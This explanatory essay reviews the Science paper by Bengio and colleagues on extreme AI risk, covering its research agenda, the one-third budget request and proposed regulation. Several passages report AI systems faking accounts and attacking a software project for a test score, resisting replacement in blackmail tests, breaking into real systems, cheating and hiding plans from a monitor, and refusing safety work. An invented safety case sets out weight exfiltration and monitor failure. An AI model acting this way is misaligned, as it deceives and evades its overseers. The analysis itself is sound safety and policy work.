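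Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Even with these advantages, the result makes the link about access to computer systems far more credible than it was in 2024, when the authors had little evidence to cite for it.

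None of these findings, alone or combined, demonstrates the whole chain. The Astra models broke into a network because AISI had asked them to, so the test measured ability, not inclination. Mythos 5 showed an inclination to use harmful means, but its attack failed and it made no lasting gain in influence. The blackmail tests involved resistance to replacement, but only in a fictional office. These were different models in different settings, and no system kept operating after people made a serious effort to stop it.

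Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers a formula that shows how much this last link matters:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

A means that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company could afford. B means that someone will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic aim, and C means that someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. The term in square brackets is the chance that B, C or both happen. D means that existing defences will prevent a catastrophe anyway. All four assume governments make no relevant changes to the rules.

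If each probability were 50 percent, the risk would be about 19 percent. If defences worked 95 percent of the time and nothing else changed, the risk would fall to about 2 percent. The 2026 tests give some information about C and about how strong an attacker might be, but very little about D, because AISI's network had no defenders and the maintainer who faced Mythos 5 needed only to refuse. Bengio doubts D because society built its defences against human attackers, and those defences may not hold against something more intelligent.

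### From lost control to extinction

The last and shortest step in the Science paper's argument is that unchecked AI advancement could end in a large-scale loss of life and the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". The authors give no citation for this and barely explain how it would happen, apart from an earlier remark that AI systems in open conflict could use weapons, including biological ones.

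A permanent loss of control would not necessarily lead to human extinction, because a system that ran the economy would not automatically have a reason to kill people. It might do so to prevent them from switching it off or building a rival, or to take the resources they depend on. Turner and colleagues recall Marvin Minsky's example of an agent that is told to prove a mathematical theorem and turns the whole planet into computing equipment.

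Both possibilities require a system that gives human survival almost no weight, and Thorstad argues that nobody has shown why training would produce one. He notes that an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. The known examples of misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals come mostly from simple systems, and none comes close to the indifference to human survival that extinction would require. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might not keep an AI's options open, because it would leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

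Mythos 5's readiness to harm real people for a test score makes Thorstad's confidence look somewhat too high. But faking accounts to win an argument with a programmer is still very far from indifference to everyone's survival. Bengio answers that even a small probability deserves attention when the possible harm is this large. That is a reason to take precautions, but it does not make the outcome more likely.

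The paper reflects this difference by claiming only that extinction could happen. Some who cite it are less careful. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that loss of control "likely results in human extinction" and call it the default outcome if superintelligent AI arrives soon. They cite the Science paper first, then four other works, one of which Barnett co-wrote. The Science paper doesn't argue that loss of control would likely lead to extinction, so support for that claim has to come from the other four.

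## The research programme and the one-third budget request

Bengio and colleagues' first answer to these dangers is research. The 2023 preprint listed five open problems. The Science paper lists nine, in two groups. Five need breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe AI. Solving the other four would help governments judge risks and limit the damage when safety measures fail.

The authors argue that developers cannot solve these problems by "simply using more computing power to train bigger models", which has produced much of AI's ability so far. The reasons differ by problem, and some are stronger than others.

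### Making AI reliably safe

*Oversight and honesty* is the problem of judging work that may be better than one's own. Oversight can become harder as systems become more capable, because people reward answers that look right to them and a more capable system can produce answers that are wrong but convincing.

*Robustness* means behaving reliably in unfamiliar situations. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research roadmap that the Science paper cites, gives the example of stop signs. A self-driving car may encounter a stop sign that is tilted or made of lights, and it should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Bengio and colleagues concede that larger models are more robust in some ways, so their claim about computing power is weakest here. But they add that other kinds of robustness do not improve with size, or even get worse.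 They cite *Adversarial policies beat superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which describes opponents built to exploit weaknesses in programs that play Go better than people.

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model. Toner and Acharya (2022) point out in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* that looking inside a model is easy, but reveals only rows of numbers that are extremely difficult to make sense of. Bigger models have more of these numbers.

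*Inclusive AI development* covers methods for reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations AI will affect. People disagree about whose values should count, so computing power cannot settle this problem. The paper cites the economist Amartya Sen on social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

The last of the five is *emerging challenges*, failures that researchers had seen only in theory or in the laboratory. For example, a system might take control of the channel that delivers its reward or exploit a flaw in its shutdown mechanism. These failures require skill, so they become more likely as models improve.

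### Coping when safety is uncertain

*Dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful. Developers need such tests because models gain abilities that nobody programmed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned arithmetic as it grew, without being specifically trained to do it. People may also discover an ability only after a model's release. Users of one image generator found that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved the pictures.

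*Evaluating alignment* means testing whether a system is inclined to use such an ability, which is difficult if it behaves differently when watched. Hendrycks and colleagues describe simple digital organisms that evolved to detect when researchers were monitoring them and to "play dead" until the monitoring ended. This behaviour evolved because it helped the organisms survive the test, without any intention to deceive.

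*Risk assessment* covers both the model and the society around it. The same hacking ability is more dangerous if anyone can use the model and hospitals run old software. *Resilience* research develops tools to detect and defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats and influence campaigns.

Resilience is meant to help when other measures fail, but it partly depends on them. Bengio and colleagues expect AI to overcome human-made defences eventually, so defenders would need powerful AI of their own, which researchers would first have to make safe.

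A recent interpretability experiment shows a similar dependence. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues built such oracles from models they had given a fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. Each oracle detected the other fixation well but often missed its own. A developer that uses a copy of a suspect model to inspect the original could miss the fault for the same reason.

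### What a failed test proves

The Science paper acknowledges that tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability more reliably than they can rule one out. A model that breaks into a test network even once has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right way to bring out the ability.

Statistics can limit the uncertainty, but only loosely. Suppose a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance that it fails all 100 is (1 − p)^100, which equals 5 percent when p is about 0.03. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 3 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after n failures and no successes the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

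A limit of 3 percent is not very reassuring. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million failed attempts in a row.

The limit also applies only to the setting tested. If the testers withheld a tool that the model needed, all 100 attempts would fail for the same reason, and another thousand would provide almost no new information. A user with that tool, a better prompt or some extra training might succeed at once. The rule assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, which is doubtful if it can detect that it is being tested.

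Bengio and colleagues conclude that decisions based on these tests need large safety margins. A developer could, for instance, tighten its security when a model completes a task much easier than the one the developer is worried about. But AI progress can erase such a margin quickly, as when the Astra models succeeded on AISI's hardened network eight months after the first success on its weakly defended one. Better tests would allow smaller margins, but testing may not be keeping up with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index report* for 2026 calls measurements of AI "increasingly difficult to rely on".

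Tests of alignment have the same weakness. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no sabotage, which is mildly encouraging, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do the work, and a refusal reveals little about what a model would do if it accepted. A good result for one model in one role also does not carry over to its successors, as Claude Mythos 5's later attack on a software project showed.

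### Where the one-third comes from

Bengio and colleagues ask major technology companies and public funders to allocate at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to this research. They do not explain why they chose a third. The Science paper cites a roadmap by Hendrycks and colleagues at the end of the request, but the roadmap does not contain the figure. The preprint cited the roadmap one sentence later, for the research problems, so Bengio and colleagues probably did not mean it as a source for the fraction.

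The one-third figure looks like a compromise. According to Fortune (2023), Hinton wanted developers to put "comparable resources" into safety in May 2023. The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* reports that he and Bengio had argued for a ratio as high as one to one. On 31 October 2023, a week after the preprint, a statement from IDAIS (2023), a series of meetings on AI safety between Chinese and Western scientists, asked developers for the same one-third share. The two requests are so close in time and wording that the second is weak evidence of independent support.

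Hinton has since given other figures. Less than a month after the Science paper asked for a third of budgets, he wanted companies to spend 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources on the problem, according to BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). In 2025 he told CBS News that the share of computing power should be "like a third" (*"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*). These figures are rough judgements about priorities.

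The authors also call a third of the budget "comparable" to what companies spend on capabilities. A company that spent the other two-thirds on capabilities would spend twice as much on them as on safety. Spending on the two would be equal only if another third went to something else, such as adapting existing models for customers. In the University of Oxford press release, Hadfield called a third "the minimum", which allows a more equal split.

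The cost depends on how a company reaches the target. Suppose it spends $3 of every $100 on safety, an invented figure.

| | Safety | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $3 | $97 | $100 |
| Moving money within the same budget | $33.30 | $66.70 | $100 |
| Adding money and cutting nothing | $48.50 | $97 | $145.50 |

Moving money to safety would cut other research by 31 percent. If the budget tripled every year, as the paper estimates spending on leading training runs does, other research would regain its old level in about four months. The greater difficulty might be spending eleven to sixteen times as much on safety without wasting it, because experienced researchers are scarce.

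A more practical weakness of the request is that there is no agreed definition of what counts. "Safety and ethical use" could include spam filters and ordinary bug fixing as well as work on deception, so a company could get much closer to a third by relabelling existing work. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown's CSET, found "no widely accepted standards for what's in and out" and had to write its own definition.

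In July 2023, before the preprint appeared, OpenAI made a narrower promise. It pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, the month *Science* published the paper. Even if the company had kept the promise in full, the team's share of its computing power would have shrunk as OpenAI acquired more chips.

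### How much safety research there is

As evidence that AI safety gets too few resources, the paper cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern it. A count of publications doesn't measure spending, because a paper may cost a few thousand dollars or many millions, and companies do much of their work without publishing it. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found just 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Those papers would barely change a worldwide count, although the three companies are among those that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors most want to spend more.

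The low end of the estimate comes from Toner and Acharya. Acharya also co-wrote the Science paper. They looked for groups of papers that cite one another and found eight related to safety, with 15,197 papers in total, or 0.8 percent of the more than 1.9 million in groups devoted mainly to AI. The count misses some safety work because it covers only robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system infers what people want. But it also includes many papers with a different purpose. More than a quarter of the papers were on reward learning, and Toner and Acharya thought much of that work aimed at things like making robots more responsive to their users.

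The paper's other source is ETO's online almanac of research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts safety at about 2 percent of AI research from 2018 to 2023, under a very broad definition. Newer data suggest a small rise. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10 percent of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety's share would then be close to 3 percent, though this estimate relies on two rounded percentages.

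The change is much larger at the leading conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, excluding that year's NeurIPS. The study defined safety more narrowly than the Science paper did, putting papers on fairness and truthfulness in separate categories. The estimate of 1 to 3 percent is therefore out of date for these conferences, although it still roughly fits AI research as a whole, which includes a vast number of applied papers.

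The growth is uneven across topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were on interpretability and only 55 on dangerous-capability evaluation, which the Science paper treats as essential for governments. Counting conference papers may understate the amount of evaluation work, since companies and government institutes often publish evaluations as reports.

None of this shows how much companies spend on safety. CBS News asked the AI laboratories Hinton had criticised how much of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a figure. Hadfield was probably right that they spend far less on safety than on capabilities, but outsiders cannot tell how much less or check whether any company has reached one-third.

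### AI as a safety researcher

Even if companies provided the money, there might not be enough people to do the research, though AI could ease that shortage. Bengio and colleagues argued that using computing power to train bigger models would not solve the safety problems, but a developer can also use it to run AI agents that work on them.

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that this can work. Their agents reduced ten known faults in AI models. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods and testing them on a small model. They could see one another's results, and each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

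On each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on three to five tests, which multiplies the shares and takes the corresponding root. A method that made no progress on one test therefore scored zero overall, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on a single test. This mattered because methods that the agents developed against only one test did not carry over to others.

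For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The contest favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

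They also tried a harder case, in which a slightly weaker model helped align a stronger one. In about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, Claude Sonnet 5 raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the same ten faults.

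A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. No detected cheat produced a winning method, but the monitor may have missed some cheating, since tests can reveal problems but can't prove there are none.

The experiment worked because every proposal received a score. Many of the problems in the Science paper have no such score, and a failure that appears only after days of independent work is slow and expensive to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

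Without a score, someone has to judge which research is worth doing, and AI is much worse at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and checked how often they preferred the same one as experienced researchers. The researchers had discussed their disagreements, and the test kept only judgements they were very confident in. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Guessing would average 50 percent, and with so few pairs it would do at least as well as the model about once in 25 tries.

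A judgment that matches the experts' can still be wrong, and experts who agree with each other only 77 percent of the time are not a firm standard. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. But *IdeaTaste* (2026), a separate test of AI research in general, supports the same conclusion. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work that human researchers later published. The models were better at finding the directions that researchers would pursue than at turning them into concrete approaches.

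Some safety questions have no experiment that would settle them, such as how a system more capable than any existing one would behave. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents three benchmarks for reasoning about such questions. For now, AI agents can greatly increase the amount of work done on problems that people have already defined and learned to measure, but people still have to find the other problems and decide which matter.

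### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so spending a third of the budget on safety could speed up the progress that worries the authors. Training models on human preferences makes them less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes them better at following instructions and therefore easier to sell. Researchers testing for dangerous capabilities look for techniques that bring out everything a model can do, and others can use the same techniques to improve its performance. The method of Chen and colleagues isn't specific to safety either, since agents that can raise a score for honesty could also try to raise one for programming.

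The Science paper does not discuss this objection, but the roadmap it cites suggests a partial answer. Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on problems that greater capability is likely to make worse, or that will become harder for other reasons. Under that test, a method for detecting deception would count towards the one-third of the budget, but a general improvement in accuracy would not. The test would also exclude much of the work that companies would do anyway for commercial reasons, which is the work they are most tempted to relabel as safety research.

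Applying it strictly would have a drawback, because companies will readily adopt a safety method that also makes a model more useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities. If a method made models safer but less useful, each developer would have a reason to leave it out and hope that its competitors used it.

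## The rules and institutions it asked for

Safety research may not succeed in time, so the Science paper also proposes limits on what developers can do in the meantime. The measures depend on one another because a regulator cannot judge whether a model is safe without information from inside the company, and that information is of little use unless the regulator can act on it.

Bengio and colleagues took most of the measures from older industries, and they name drugs, finance and nuclear energy as fields where government oversight reduces risk. They also warn that AI could "behave adversarially". Unlike a drug, an AI system might act differently when an inspector is watching.

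Governments have since enacted several of the measures the paper proposed, though not necessarily because of it. For example, EU governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day after the paper came out, but negotiators had settled the law's main content in December 2023.

- The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice spells out how. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine these developers began in August 2026.
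- California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report the gravest incidents. Fines reach $1 million per violation.
- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

The United States has no comparable federal law. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

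### Expert regulators

Bengio and colleagues want national bodies that understand the technology and can act quickly. To show how far governments had to go, the University of Oxford press release compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

Comparing the institute's budget with the FDA's overstates the gap. The FDA oversees food, medicines and medical devices, and it can keep a drug off the market, while the institute had no rules to enforce. Britain had given its own institute an initial £100 million. Still, $10 million pays for only a few dozen specialists at the salaries AI companies offer, and a regulator would need many more to check several developers' safety arguments in depth.

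The FDA also shows one way to pay for them. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the agency's review work. But a regulator may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay for it, and an AI regulator might also depend on them for expertise.

The European Commission's AI Office is the nearest existing body to the one "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" describes, because it combines technical staff with legal powers. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still has no general power to regulate. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force can press companies to act, but it is not an independent regulator with duties set by Congress.

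### Seeing inside the companies

The paper calls for whistleblower protection because employees may learn of a danger long before anyone outside the company does. Finance has had such rules for decades. After the Enron scandal, Congress banned listed companies from punishing staff who report fraud. A dangerous decision about AI may be legal, so protecting only reports of lawbreaking would not be enough.

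SB 53 deals with this by also covering reports of a substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, but it protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might have no protection under this law.

Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026. One of them believed the reason was "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". This is one side's account. Whether SB 53 would help them depends on their jobs and what they had reported, which a court would have to examine.

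Incident reporting is standard in aviation, where investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's limit is 72 hours. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but not during tests designed to provoke that behaviour. The security incidents of 2026 injured nobody and happened during tests, so most of them probably did not meet the definition, though Anthropic and AISI published their accounts anyway.

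A company also cannot report what it has not noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic discovered only in August, while gathering files for METR, and these contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A 15-day deadline would have made little difference to an incident that went unnoticed for seven months.

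Registration would give governments a list of frontier systems, with key facts about each and its training data. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met the Act's threshold for the most powerful models. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report very large training runs. The paper cites this order as one of the "initial guidelines or regulations". President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

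Bengio and colleagues also want governments to monitor supercomputer use, presumably because a register contains only what companies declare, whereas a data centre's owner could confirm or contradict a developer's account. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act sets up such monitoring.

### Access for auditors

An auditor with "black-box" access can only send a model questions and read its answers. "White-box" access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and the activity inside the network. Fine-tuning access also lets the auditor train the model a little more, which can reveal an ability hidden by the model's refusals. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require all of this on the developer's premises and from the start of development. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has already spent the money to develop it, and staff may have used it internally for months.

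There is a precedent in banking, where some regulators place supervisors inside large banks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, referred to it in September 2026 when he pledged "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). But each additional person with access to a model's weights increases the risk of theft, and the paper also calls for security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers. The demands for access and security conflict unless auditors work under the same restrictions as the company's own staff.

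So far American companies have mostly chosen how much access to give. SB 53 makes them disclose how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), so the auditors will start before those standards exist.

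### A safety case and how it fails

Because tests can miss dangers, the paper puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to submit a safety case made up of claims that evidence could prove false. The government would decide how much risk is acceptable and employ experts to look for flaws. The paper cites guidance on safety cases from European air traffic control, from the FDA on infusion pumps, and from Britain's defence ministry on military equipment.

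In an invented example, a company wants to use a model as a coding assistant on its own network for six months. Its top claim, supported by four sub-claims, is that the model will not copy its weights out of the company.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A. The model cannot break out of the machine it works on | It failed in all 300 attempts during tests |
| B. A monitor would detect copying within ten minutes | The monitor caught 196 of 200 staged attempts |
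| C. Copying the weights would take more than five hours | They fill 2 terabytes, and the outgoing line carries at most 100 megabytes a second |
| D. That line is the only way out | Engineers inspected the network settings |

The arithmetic for C is 2,000,000 megabytes divided by 100 megabytes a second, or 20,000 seconds, which is about five and a half hours.

The case has two lines of defence. If A is false and the model breaks out, B and C still give staff several hours to stop it. If the monitor fails, A may still hold. By the rule of three, the model breaks out in at most about 1 percent of attempts, and the monitor missed 2 percent. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per attempt that both defences fail. This estimate is too low if a model clever enough to break out is also better at hiding from the monitor.

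Suppose D is false because someone has misconfigured the network and left a second connection to the internet. The monitor does not watch that connection, so B does not apply to it. The connection has no speed limit, so C does not apply either. The 300 attempts took place on a machine without it, so they provide little evidence for A. This one false sub-claim removes the support for the whole case, even though every measurement was correct. The model may still be harmless, but under the paper's burden of proof the company would have to stop using it until it had repaired the argument.

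The example is not far-fetched, because a similar misconfiguration was behind Anthropic's four incidents.

Safety cases have failed in the industries that invented them. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. AI developers may be tempted to assume the same of a model whose predecessors have behaved well.

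The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case for AI. A company that signs the code of practice agrees to send the AI Office a report, normally before releasing a model, explaining why it considers the model's most serious risks acceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. Bengio was one of the independent experts who led the drafting of the code, so any resemblance to the paper may come from his work on it.

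### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published something close to a safety case of its own. It began with Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which the company described as practice for possible obligations under its own safety policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is much longer. To argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes, it makes eight main claims, including these:

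- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely".
- If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Four sub-claims support the second of these. They rely, respectively, on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately corrupted training, how Anthropic trained the new models, and tests of the new models' behaviour. Each alone supports, at most, the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they do not share a weakness. If a model recognised when people were testing it, that might make both the experience with earlier models and the new tests unreliable as evidence. Anthropic lists such awareness among the report's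 limitations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion and that the risk had been low in July. Unlike Anthropic, they thought the models were safe mainly because they were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of their training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

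An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited stops working as models improve. Bengio and colleagues saw a political advantage in safety cases because weak systems would pass easily. The METR review illustrates how stronger systems face a harder test, since the next model will need a better argument and Anthropic does not yet have one that METR finds convincing.

The review also shows what outsiders can add. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, and because of examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But they had no other inside information, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A veto is still a serious flaw in an audit, because the public might never learn of a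 review that a company blocked.

An earlier review by METR (2026) shows the value of the burden of proof even more clearly. It examined Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A regulator applying the paper's rule would have sent the report back, even though its conclusion was probably correct.

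Gyges argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff, has close social ties to the company, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Its reviews are blunt, which counts against the suspicion that it goes easy on Anthropic. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR found the evidence inadequate twice and neither finding obliged Anthropic to do anything.

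Cotra, one of METR's own staff, thinks the whole approach may be premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to "verify" or "disprove". For example, almost any outcome is compatible with "somewhat unlikely". Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators. For its November study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, METR obtained deeper access and the right to disclose whether its findings depended on material the company had redacted. That is better than a veto, although the redactions were extensive.

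### Liability

The paper also proposes that developers and owners of frontier AI pay for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Courts apply similar principles to cars, medicines and other products. Bengio and colleagues add that the rule should cover harm that foreseeably results from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour the developer cannot predict. Otherwise a company that knew it could not predict its model could escape responsibility by saying that the model's behaviour surprised it.

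Liability gives companies a reason to take care without the government having to specify how. It works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion faces a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and could remove the danger for $5 billion. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, and it would save money by doing nothing. Liability can therefore supplement safety cases and inspections but cannot replace them.

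A new EU directive makes it easier to claim compensation for defective products, explicitly including software, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. SB 53 penalises developers that break its rules but does not create a new right to compensation for people whom a model harms. In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Without that wording, a court considering an attack like the one Claude Mythos 5 made on a software project during AISI's test would have to decide how much of the blame belonged to the developer and how much to the tester.

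### If-then commitments

Legislation takes years, so Bengio and colleagues asked companies to make if-then commitments in the meantime. A company might promise, for example, that if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will protect the weights against theft and block dangerous requests before release. The authors wanted these commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny, and wanted regulators to turn the best of them into rules for all companies.

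According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea in 2023, and a company tried out the first such policy that September, before the preprint appeared. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The Science paper was published only a day earlier, too late to shape the commitments.

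Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a policy, and the policies varied.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the release of models | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

Only eight of the twenty companies had therefore published conditions under which they would stop developing a model, although all had signed the pledge.

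A company can also rewrite its promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That is a reasonable argument, because a company that stops alone may simply lose its place to a less careful one. But a promise that lapses when competitors continue does not help with the race that worries Bengio and colleagues. Companies sometimes slow down without being required to. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training in 2026 to improve safety.

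Legislators have since made such policies partly binding. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains its thresholds. A developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. But developers still choose their own thresholds, so the law does little to prevent weak commitments.

### Capability triggers

Bengio and colleagues call automatic triggers "the key" to policy that can handle sudden breakthroughs and win support from people with different forecasts.

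An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose strict rules cause society a loss of 10 whenever they are in force, and reaching a dangerous milestone without them causes a loss of 100. One legislator thinks there is an 80 percent chance of reaching the milestone in the next few years, and another thinks the chance is 5 percent. The table gives the loss each would expect.

| Policy | Expects it soon (80%) | Doubts it (5%) |
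|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 10 | 10 |
| No rules | 80 | 5 |
| Rules that start at the milestone | 8 | 0.5 |
| The same, but the test misses the milestone half the time | 44 | 2.75 |

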